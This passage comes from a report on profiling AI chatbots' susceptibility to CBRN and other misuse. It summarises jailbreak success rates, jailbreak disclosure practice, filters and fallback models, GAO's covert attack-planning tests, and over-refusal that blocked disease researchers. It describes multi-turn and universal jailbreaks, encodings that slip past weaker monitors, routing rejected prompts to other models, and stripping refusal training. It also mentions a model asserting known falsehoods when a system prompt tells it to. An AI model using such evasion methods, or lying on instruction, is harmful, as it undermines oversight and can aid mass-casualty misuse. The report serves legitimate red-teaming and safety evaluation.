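The tracker has two gaps that matter for a CBRN profile: its nine risk areas leave out radiological and nuclear misuse, and a break rate alone doesn't show whether a model also refuses harmless questions. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, Claude's restrictions reportedly got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control working on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

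Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

### Cisco's tests of longer conversations

The tracker combines single messages and conversations in one figure. Conley and Chang (2026) separated them in *Proprietary Problems*. At Cisco, the networking and security company, they sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models from five developers. They then ran an average of about 466 attacks per model in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table gives attack success rates for some of the models, across harms in general.

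| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 2% | 11% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 3% | 25% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 18% | 73% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on** | 24% | 43% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off** | 34% | 88% |
| **Nova 2 Lite** | 34% | 8% |

On single prompts, GPT-5.4 looked almost as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5, but in conversations it failed more than twice as often. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did poorly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models in conversations. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, summarised in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), found that attacks succeeded two to ten times as often in conversations as on single prompts.

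The extra turns may not explain the whole gap. Cisco ran fewer than 100 conversations per model, each containing several attacks, so these can't have been the same 2,006 requests with follow-up messages added. Part of the Nova result may come from an unusually hard set of single prompts, since Conley and Chang say that their colleagues deliberately included prompts with high success rates.

Success rates varied almost as widely across harm categories as across models. Across all 15 models, 61.3% of the 75 attacks about murder succeeded, compared with 3.7% of the 54 about bomb threats. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 50–72% and 1–13%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, at least for the prompts Cisco used. But most categories had only five attacks per model. If three of the five succeed, the interval runs from 23% to 88%, which is too wide to be useful for profiling one model. Conley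 and Chang warn against using results for individual categories on individual models that way. The categories they highlight do not include chemical or biological weapons.

In July 2026, Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Cisco's researchers had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons. This shows that the safeguards can fail, but without a success rate it doesn't show which of the three is weakest, or whether safeguards are weaker for biology than for other harms.

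Some coverage gives an attack success rate that seems to come from the earlier study. The headline of Constantin (2026), *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, also says that attack success rates hit 88%. That figure matches the May result across harms in general for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. Grok isn't one of the three chatbots named in the reports about biology.

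Models from the same developer can differ as much as models from different developers. In October 2025, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* reported NBC News tests of several OpenAI models. Two open-weight models, oss-20b and oss-120b, gave explicit answers to 97.2% of 250 harmful queries. GPT-5-mini failed in 49% of attempts, and GPT-5 failed in none of 20. Twenty attempts are enough to show that GPT-5 failed less often than the other three models, but too few to show that it was safe.

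### Does any order of the CBRN domains repeat?

Four comparisons give some ranking of the domains.

| Source | Models | Chemistry against biology | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kumar and colleagues** | Ten, from 2025 | Chemistry weaker | Both stronger than biology |
| **Jin and colleagues** | Claude Opus 4 | Chemistry weaker | Not tested |
| **FAR.AI's leaderboard** | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chemistry much weaker | Weaker than biology |
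| **Gray Swan** | Three from late 2026 | Biology slightly weaker | Not tested |

Protections were weaker for chemistry than for biology in three of the four comparisons, which is the closest they come to a repeated finding. Xander Davies's account of AISI's testing is consistent with this, since his team needed hours to break one model's biological protections and minutes for other harms. Gray Swan's figures, which come from the newest models, are the exception. On radiological and nuclear requests, the only two studies with data contradict each other.

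Developers' priorities could explain much of this. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies attributes the progress in safeguards to effort and investment, and says there isn't yet evidence that models become robust just by getting smarter. If so, safeguards are strong in the domains developers have worked on. Biology got that attention first, and chemistry would catch up once developers extended the same protections to it. That sequence fits the change between FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 and Gray Swan's in November. It fits the Enkrypt study less well, because safeguards in that study were weaker for biology than for the two domains developers had supposedly neglected.

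The studies also use different measures, which can rank the same model's domains in opposite orders. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks in each domain. In biology, every attack works on 6% of requests. In chemistry, five attacks work on all requests and the other 95 work on none. Biology looks weaker by break rate, at 6% compared with 5% for chemistry. But chemistry is far weaker by FAR.AI's measure, because it has five universal jailbreaks and biology has none. Gray Swan's small gap in the opposite direction could therefore be compatible with FAR.AI's large one, even if both had tested the same models.

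Differences in the prompts are another likely cause. FAR.AI built the *ClearHarm* dataset in response to the complaint that many benchmark questions are only ambiguously harmful, so a model may answer them without breaking its developer's rules. Biology has many such questions because the same laboratory knowledge can be used for vaccine research and weapons. A biological set with more borderline requests than the chemical set would give a higher failure rate for biology even if the model's defences were equally strong in both areas.

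A model can be about equally susceptible to every harm tested. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request, but that 98–100% of requests succeeded under attack in every domain. Testing with direct requests alone would also have shown no difference between domains, but with a success rate of 0% in each.

These rankings may not hold for a new model. Within CBRN, the published evidence suggests that susceptibility varies much more between models than between domains. The type of harm matters more when tests cover a broader range of harms, as in Cisco's comparison of murder with bomb threats.

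### Whether to publish the results

A table of failure rates helps a hospital or a bank choose a model. It could also help someone looking for the easiest model to misuse, and testers disagree about how much to publish.

Amy Chang of Cisco told Help Net Security that buyers and regulators should ask how a model holds up against adaptive attacks over many turns. They can't answer that from most public data, which comes from developers' own tests. In remarks iAfrica relays from TechCrunch's reporting, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter similarly argues that a company hosting an open-weight model itself needs to know how the model behaves by default. He also hopes public rankings will push developers to compete on safety.

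FAR.AI's own press release raises the opposing concern. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model can move to another. It also names the two models that broke and gives a price for breaking each.

How much published results help a misuser depends on how detailed they are. A table of results by broad domain shows roughly what someone could learn in an evening by trying the same request on several chatbots. A working jailbreak would help a misuser far more, as would a fine-grained profile showing which stage of a project a model will help with. This is a reason to publish rates by model and broad domain but withhold the prompts, attacks and answers.

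Testers hold back material in different ways. Kumar and colleagues told the affected developers before publication, and withheld their full prompt set and the code for disguising text. MLCommons removed the names of the 39 systems from its jailbreak results. The US Government Accountability Office withheld more from a covert test that it published in November 2026. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, investigators tested two popular chatbots on a bombing scenario and two on an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused at first but later produced a plan in under 12 hours. The office labelled the chatbots A to D and withheld its prompts and some details of the plans.

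Anonymous results can alert a legislator to a general problem, but they don't help buyers or put pressure on any particular developer to improve. Because Enkrypt's prompts are secret, outsiders can't check whether its chemical requests were easier than its nuclear ones, which is the main thing anyone relying on its ranking needs to know.

The dispute is sharper over individual jailbreaks, because a developer can often fix one if it hears about it in time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no good way to report jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic accept CBRN jailbreaks only through programmes that select their participants and require secrecy. Anthropic requires it even for weaknesses it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting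 security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced chemical weapons guidance, and received only an automated reply.

They also object that developers, who have a reputation to protect, grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria. A developer may prefer not to acknowledge a report, since a written record of a known weakness could help someone suing it for negligence.

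Their remedy comes from computer security, where researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the vendor fixed it, then published. The proposed secrecy agreements would cover harmful answers and full prompts but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also warn governments and any other developer whose model has the same weakness. The longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, coordinate fixes and publish statistics for each model. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and publishes its own rankings, so he has a stake in how such a system would work.

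Google disagrees with Barton-Cooper and Gleave about what a reporting scheme could achieve. It says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it prefers the feedback buttons in its products. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also found that the buttons don't let users describe an attack method or learn whether anyone has acted on their report.

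Anthropic has taken a step towards openness on cyber misuse by starting a programme for reporting possible jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. They would like the same for CBRN. Openness is harder to justify there, because even a general description might lead a skilled reader to the method, and the harm could be much greater.

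An embargo does little for open-weight models, since the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues say FAR.AI's policy is to report flaws to the developer when a patch is possible, and to share unpatched or unpatchable flaws with the wider community. Companies that host an affected model can then add their own filters or switch to another model, but neither step stops someone from misusing a private copy.

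## How the deployment changes the profile

Most published comparisons list results by model name, but the testers attacked a whole deployment. The same weights (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour) can fail much more or less often in a different deployment. A company building its own product on a model therefore can't assume that the public chatbot's profile applies.

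### One model under two names

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, confirms that these two models have identical weights. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly.

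Anthropic judges that this model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. Both judgements are about the weights, so they apply equally to Fable and Mythos. But how often a user can get that help depends on the safeguards, so a biology failure rate measured on one version would be a poor guide to the other.

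Even two profiles would not be enough, because Anthropic relaxes its life-sciences safeguards through one vetting programme and plans to relax its cyber safeguards through another. A vetted biologist may therefore still face the ordinary cyber filters. Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses, also runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. The system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in one place and none in another, so readers have to check which configuration produced each result.

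Testing a less protected version is useful even if only the public version matters. The forbidden information that AISI extracted with universal jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. Results from the less protected version therefore show roughly what an attacker would gain by jailbreaking the public one.

### System prompts and refusal training

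A system prompt can change a model's behaviour in any harm category. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations. A business that writes its own system prompt may not get that benefit.

A system prompt can also increase the risk of misinformation. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to in the system prompt and the harm seemed low. Testers measuring misinformation should therefore use the operator's real system prompt.

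Refusal training changes the model's weights, so its effects persist in every deployment unless someone removes them. It can cover any harm the developer included, but coverage is often patchy. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in categories where they refused others. Newer models aren't always better, and Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

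### Why a biology filter may not help with radiological questions

A filter runs separately from the model. AISI points out that a developer may design one for a single category of misuse, which leaves other categories much easier to attack. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the June release, lists five subjects that Fable 5's filters flag: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Radiological and nuclear threats are not on the list. Fable 5 may still have a filter for them, but if it doesn't, refusal training is the only safeguard against the model answering a radiological question.

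FAR.AI found that Gemini's systems blocked nearly all plain biological requests but none of the radiological or nuclear ones.

Developers have reasons to leave such gaps, since each filter needs its own examples and definition of what to block, and interrupts some legitimate users. AISI suggests that categories with fewer benign uses may be easier to defend. By that reasoning, a filter for nuclear weapons design might be easy to add, while one for radioactive sources would have to allow questions from hospitals and industry.

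A filter can make a deployed model much more susceptible to one harm than another, even if the model itself handles both equally well. Suppose a model's refusal training fails against 20% of attacks in both biology and radiology, and its developer adds a biology filter that misses 10% of biology attacks. The table shows failure rates for three invented deployments of this model.

| Deployment | Biological | Radiological |
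|---|---|---|
| **Public chatbot with the biology filter** | 2% | 20% |
| **Version for vetted biologists, without the filter** | 20% | 20% |
| **Self-hosted copy with refusal training removed** | Near 100% | Near 100% |

The 2% comes from multiplying 20% by 10%, which assumes that the filter and the refusal training fail independently. If the same disguises get past both, the rate could be as high as 10%. A team therefore can't work out a deployment's failure rate from separate scores for each layer, and has to attack the whole system.

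Upgrading the model can also make an unchanged filter less effective. AISI gives the example of an attacker and a model conversing in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. A more capable model may understand more of these languages and encodings, so it can be easier to attack than its predecessor unless the developer also improves the monitor.

### When another model gives the answer

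Some filters pass a request to a different model instead of blocking it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 can be set to refuse a flagged request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that Fable falls back to Opus 4.8 for most requests about biology and chemistry. Fable 5's chemical and biological profile therefore depends largely on how Opus 4.8 responds. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.8 rarely complied, but when it did, its answers were the most severe of any model's.

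Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, but flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. A team that reused its old biology results would therefore be relying on tests of a different model. Fable 5 indicates when another model is answering, so testers can record which model wrote each reply.

Companies that resell access to models can send prompts that one model rejects to another. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a case in which Claude blocked researchers' request for help with a grant proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic later discovered that the researchers were using a third-party platform that did this automatically.

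Claude's safeguards worked in that case, but the platform could still have supplied an answer. If the first model answers 2% of harmful requests and the second answers 50% of those the first rejects, the platform answers 51%. A developer's profile of the first model would show only the 2% rate.

### Accounts and vetted access

Providers can also decide how much help to give based on who is asking. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users for access to advanced capabilities and monitor account activity. Monitoring works best against harms that take many requests, such as planning an attack, because the provider has time to notice a pattern, but it does little to prevent harms that take only one message, such as a single piece of abuse.

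These checks can also interfere with testing. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted suspicious accounts to older, less capable models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. A red team routinely sends suspicious requests, so it should agree with the provider on how its accounts will be treated, or at least check which model is answering. Otherwise, it might attribute an old model's results to a new one.

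### Tools and web search

Tools matter most for harms that depend on current facts or on taking actions. With web search, a model can find a private person's address that it never learned, and being able to run code helps with hacking.

AISI measured how much the surrounding software can add to a model's capabilities. Refining a leading model's system prompt and giving it more tools raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With AISI's best setup, the model reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the text-processing budget that an unrefined setup needed. In biology, models with web tools could find relevant data in online databases when given only high-level instructions, but still struggled to complete a full design task.

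These are gains in capability, so they may not show up in a susceptibility profile. A chatbot that complies with 3% of chemical requests might still comply with 3% after its developer adds web search, but with more accurate answers. The team should repeat its capability checks as well as its attacks.

### Fine-tuning and open weights

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a customer's own examples. AISI warns that fine-tuning access may introduce vulnerabilities that are hard to mitigate. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it can weaken refusals for any harm. Filters that the provider runs separately can stay in place. If those filters cover biology but not fraud, a fine-tuned model might become much less protected against fraud while staying well protected against biological misuse.

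Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also avoid the filters. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove refusal training and that users can disable monitoring models. For a determined misuser, susceptibility is therefore close to 100% in every row of the profile, and the model's knowledge of each subject becomes the main limit on harm.

Developers can try to limit that knowledge by removing harmful sources from the training data. AISI describes early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving benign ones, but says it is still unclear how well it works in practice.

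A hospital that hosts an open-weight model is in a different position from the misuser, because it controls the copy that its staff use. It can keep the refusal training, add filters and monitor accounts, so a susceptibility profile of its own deployment is still worthwhile.

### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 without telling their developers. It released the results in November as report GAO-27-108814. The tests are a rare example of a government body attacking public products through ordinary accounts, with every layer of protection in place.

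GAO's internal experts chose a mass-casualty bombing and a power-grid attack meant to damage the economy as the two scenarios, according to Homeland Security News Wire. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO used survey and web-traffic data to select four widely used American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

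All four platforms limited what they provided, such as by refusing requests or removing information, but investigators obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. MeriTalk explains that the investigators assembled the attack plans themselves, combining the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. Many headlines instead credited the chatbots with producing whole plans.

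GAO judged the plans largely viable after consulting experts and visiting sites. Associated Press' *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the plans also contained mistakes, including misplaced roads and a failure to account for high walls. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that GAO did not test every instruction.

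Account monitoring seems to have done little to stop the investigators. One provider suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

The tests show that a determined person could get this kind of help from each of the four products at that time. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) confirms that GAO ran only one test per platform, so the results can't show which product was safest. With one success in one test, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

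Random assignment kept GAO from deliberately giving a platform the easier scenario, but two platforms per scenario were too few to balance out differences in difficulty. Ranking the platforms would require testing each one many times on both scenarios. The anonymous labels also prevent readers from matching results to products. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and no basis for comparing platforms.

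If each platform would have resisted half of such attempts, there was only a 1 in 16 chance that all four would fail. Together, the four results are therefore some evidence that public safeguards were unreliable against skilled investigators with several hours to spend.

The tests provide much less evidence about uplift. Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline for what the investigators could have found without AI. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. Neither scenario involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the results can't be used to fill in those rows of a profile.

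### What the companies' replies add

OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three, less than 1%, fell short of its own policies. But the investigators could also use acceptable answers when assembling a plan, which suggests how an attack can succeed despite a low failure rate. A profile that grades each answer separately would miss harm that builds up across answers.

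OpenAI then sent the same requests to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. FedScoop reports that Astra refused the prompts behind the three problem responses. This is encouraging, but a new round of testing would be stronger evidence, because the investigators had adapted their prompts to the old model's replies and would presumably have adapted to Astra's refusals too. Nobody outside OpenAI verified the result in the report.

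SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it moderates different types of account differently. GAO used paid American accounts, which SpaceXAI considers less risky than free or foreign ones. If the company moderates paid American accounts less strictly, GAO's result may not hold for Grok's other users.

### The cost of tight filters

A developer can lower the failure rate in any row by blocking more of the subject, but legitimate users then lose access. During a hantavirus outbreak, for example, Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Digital Trends based its account on a Wall Street Journal investigation, and Constantin's report that the CDC was blocked probably relied on the same investigation.

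In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist working on a vaccine for Lassa fever in Nigeria describes similar restrictions. Neither report identifies the safeguard responsible, so it is unclear whether the researchers needed a better filter or vetted access. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but both involved people trying to prevent disease, who have good reason to ask detailed questions about pathogens.

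Even an accurate filter will block mostly legitimate requests, because misuse is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 biology requests is malicious, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

Companies strike this balance differently. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's leaders did not want its models to refuse too many biology questions, since people in public health and drug discovery depend on the answers. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's cyber filters will block some harmless requests, although it says they make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. A team should run benign twins on each deployment to measure how often it refuses harmless requests, because the filters differ.

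Vetted access is a sensible compromise, since it lets a developer keep tight filters for the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests building on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous materials. That approach would suit large companies better than small university laboratories. Approval would also have to be quick, because a researcher responding to an outbreak can't wait weeks.

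### When to test again

A profile is out of date once the deployment or its use changes in a way that could affect the results, but a team doesn't have to repeat every test each time.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| **New model, including a new fallback model** | Every harm that the model handles |
| **New tool** | Harms that the tool could assist, along with the model's capability |
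| **New user group** | Harms close to those users' legitimate work, in the languages they use |
| **Changed filter** | The filter's own subject and neighbouring ones, with benign twins |
| **Misuse found by monitoring** | The harm involved first, then the same method on other harms |

Several of these changes can happen at once. In a statement quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, SpaceXAI said it had improved every layer of its technology, including training, moderation and configuration, since GAO's tests. If so, GAO's result for Grok applies to an earlier deployment, and only new tests can show whether the current one is better.

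An upgrade can also change what users ask. Digital Trends reports that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in summer 2025. Experts who later read some of the conversations reportedly judged some of the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved. Conversations like these can supply test prompts that a red team might not think of, if the company handles users' data properly.

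Reports from outsiders should also prompt new tests. According to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon raised concerns that users could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models, including some open-source ones, could do the same things. Follow-up tests could check this claim by sending the same requests to those models, and could also check whether Anthropic's eventual fix works.

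A quick recheck after a change can miss a real increase in failures. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 5% with 80% probability takes about 590 independent prompts before the change and another 590 after it. A team that can't run that many for every harm should focus on the most severe harms that the change could affect.

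## Deciding what to test in depth

A susceptibility profile shows where a deployment fails, but a team still has to decide which harm categories its specialists should test. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) lists the scarcity of such specialists among the main obstacles to assessing misuse. The team therefore needs a rule for ranking the categories and a suitable test for each one it picks.

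### Four ways to rank the categories

- **Highest failure rate:** test the category where the model fails most often.
- **Expected harm:** multiply the failure rate by severity (how much damage a harmful answer does on average) and exposure (how often people try to misuse this deployment in that way), then test the category with the highest product.
- **Greatest uncertainty:** test the category whose failure rate has the widest interval.
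- **Value of information:** test where the result is most likely to change a decision, weighted by how much the decision matters.

The invented chatbot from the worked example failed on 36 of 300 fraud prompts, 9 of 300 chemical, none of 50 biological, 2 of 20 radiological and none of 300 nuclear. With these results, each rule leads to a different next test.

| Rule | Next category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
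| **Highest failure rate** | Fraud | It has the highest rate, at 12% |
| **Expected harm** | Chemical | It comes narrowly first on the invented weights below |
| **Greatest uncertainty** | Radiological | Its interval runs from 2.8% to 30.1% |
| **Value of information** | Biological | More results could change the developer's decision about a filter |

Ranking by failure rate is simple and works well when the harms are about equally serious, but these harms aren't. The developer also knows enough about fraud to start fixing it. Another 300 fraud prompts would make the 12% estimate more precise without changing what it should do.

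Ranking by uncertainty corrects for small samples, but the width of an interval is a crude guide. For a given number of prompts, intervals are wider when the rate is nearer 50%, so fraud's interval is 7.4 percentage points wide and biology's is 7.1, even though fraud had six times as many prompts. A team that ranked strictly by width would return to fraud before biology. Width also doesn't show who should do the testing. The radiological interval is wide because the team sent only 20 prompts, and it can send 280 more without a specialist.

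### How much the severity weights matter

Calculating expected harm requires figures that a profile doesn't contain. In the table below, severity is the average damage from one harmful answer, including the many that cause no damage, on a scale where fraud is 1. Exposure is the number of malicious requests in each category out of every 100 that the chatbot receives. All of these weights are invented.

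| Category | Severity | Exposure | Expected harm, observed rate | Expected harm, adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | 1 | 90 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| **Chemical** | 100 | 4 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| **Biological** | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 57.7 |
| **Radiological** | 50 | 2 | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| **Nuclear** | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 |

With the observed rates, chemical narrowly ranks first. Fraud would overtake it if the chemical severity weight were below 90 instead of 100, and radiological would come first if its severity weight were above 60 instead of 50. Nobody can estimate these weights to within 20%, so the order of the top three means very little.

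The observed rates also produce an absurd result for biology. Its failure rate is 0%, so its expected harm is zero however severe the team considers a biological attack. The adjusted column avoids this by adding one failure and one safe answer to each category's counts, as Thompson sampling does. This raises biology's estimated failure rate to 1 in 52, or 1.9%, and makes its expected harm more than four times that of any other category.

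Biology would still rank first if the weights changed a lot. Its severity could fall from 1,000 to about 240 before radiological matched it. Biology also ranks first under another common adjustment, adding half a failure and half a safe answer, which gives it 29.4 and chemical, the next highest, 12.6. But biology's estimate comes from the adjustment, not from any failure the team saw, so it is a reason to test biology further, not evidence that the chatbot is weak there.

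The choice of severity scale matters more than any single weight. Many teams rate severity from 1 to 5, which makes a biological attack count as at most five times as bad as a fraud. Few people believe that. If fraud scored 1, radiological 3, chemical 4, and biological and nuclear 5, fraud's expected harm would be more than 13 times that of any other category, even with the adjusted rates. A team that multiplies severity by other numbers should let the weights span several orders of magnitude, then vary them to see which parts of the ranking stay the same.

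### Testing where the result could change a decision

Suppose the chatbot's developer can add a filter for any category. Filters annoy legitimate users, so the developer will add one only if it believes the failure rate is above 5% for fraud or 1.5% for a CBRN domain. The intervals for fraud, chemical and radiological are above their thresholds, so the developer should add those three filters. The nuclear interval, 0–1.3%, is below its threshold, so no filter is needed there. Only biology's interval, 0–7.1%, includes its threshold.

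This is why the two rules lead to different choices, even though both favour categories with few samples. The team knows much less about the radiological failure rate than about the biological one, but it knows enough about the radiological rate to choose a filter.

The weights above allow a rough estimate of what more biology testing is worth:

1. Severity of 1,000 times exposure of 3 gives 3,000, so a failure rate of *r* causes 3,000*r* units of expected harm. If 1.5% is the point where a filter becomes worthwhile, the filter must cost 45 units in lost legitimate use.
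2. At the adjusted rate of 1.9%, the expected harm without a filter is 57.7 units. If the developer had to decide today, it should therefore add the filter.
3. However, the probability curve for biology gives a 54% chance that the true rate is below 1.5%, in which case the filter would cost more than it saved.
4. If the developer could learn the true rate, it would choose the cheaper option each time, and its average cost would fall from 45 units to 31.4.

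The difference, 13.6 units, is the most that measuring the biological failure rate further could be worth for this decision. The same calculation gives less than 0.05 units for each of the other categories. The calculation assumes that a filter would stop every harmful answer, which no real filter does.

The result depends on the thresholds as well as the weights. With a CBRN threshold of 1%, the nuclear decision would also be unresolved, and with a threshold of 2%, the chemical decision would also be unresolved. Biology would stay unresolved in both cases. But if the developer had already promised regulators a biology filter, another few hundred biology prompts would not affect this decision, however severe the harm.

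The calculation also depends on the grading being correct. The radiological decision is based on only two failures, and if both were false alarms, the count would be 0 in 20, with an interval of 0–16.1%. Having a specialist read those two answers is therefore one of the easiest useful tests to run.

A sensible plan for the chatbot would use all of this:

| Step | Who does it | How the result could change the plan |
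|---|---|---|
| **Read the 2 radiological and 9 chemical failures** | Specialists, in a few hours | False alarms could reopen the decision on either filter |
| **Send 250 more biological and 280 more radiological prompts** | Automated system | No biological failures would bring the upper limit down to 1.3%, below the threshold |
| **Probe biology in depth** | Biosecurity specialists | A reliable attack or accurate answers would justify stronger safeguards |
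| **Fix fraud, then retest** | Developer and general red team | A high rate after the fix would require a different safeguard |
| **Review the nuclear prompts** | Nuclear security specialist | Unrealistic prompts would mean the zero says little |

Experts still test the model on biology even if the extra prompts produce no failures, because a standard set of prompts may not include the approaches a specialist would try.

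### If CBRN gets tested anyway

If biology goes to specialists whatever the profile shows, the team seems to have wasted its broad biology prompts. Much existing practice supports this objection. The EU code makes CBRN one of its four compulsory risks, and Anthropic's frontier-threats project started with threat models rather than failure rates. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can study national security risks.

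The objection is right about whether to test biology. But CBRN covers far more than specialists have time to examine, so they still have to choose what to test in depth. A profile can help them choose in several ways.

First, it can reveal a neglected domain. Programmes that always test CBRN may still concentrate on only some of its domains. NIST's guidance has long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on radiological or nuclear misuse. If the chatbot's developer had booked only biologists, the two radiological failures would be a reason to look for a radiological expert too.

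The stage of the project also affects which expert to choose. NIST distinguishes technical barriers, such as gaps in scientific knowledge, from operational ones, such as equipment, money and suppliers' checks on customers. It also lists motivational barriers, including the belief that a project is too difficult to attempt. If a model mostly fails on operational questions, someone who understands export controls may be more useful than a laboratory scientist.

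Comparing results across languages can also save expert time. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' later training was only in English, but refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. A team with a similar result could reasonably keep its specialists working in one language. The finding may not extend to languages with less training data.

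How users reach the model can matter more. In another of Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, a model that accepted both text and images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the instructions came in an image. CBRN specialists who tested only text would have missed this weakness. Broad red teaming can find such a difference using milder harms, and specialists can then check whether it also applies to CBRN requests.

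CAISI's tests of models without safeguards show what the model could contribute to an attack, but they can't replace the profile, which identifies which ways of getting that help still work on the public version.

The broad pass does need to be large enough to support these choices. If the team divided its 50 biological prompts evenly among four stages, each stage would get about 12, and the team would miss a 10% failure rate in one of them more than a quarter of the time. The objection therefore applies to a profile with a single small CBRN row, which gives specialists little guidance on where to start.

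Broad probing can also reveal risks that nobody planned to test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that when outside testers tried GPT-4o's speech features, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards and automated tests for that behaviour.

### Bing Chat

Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat, a search assistant it released in February 2023, is an early example of a broad round followed by a more targeted one. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* describes the testing process.

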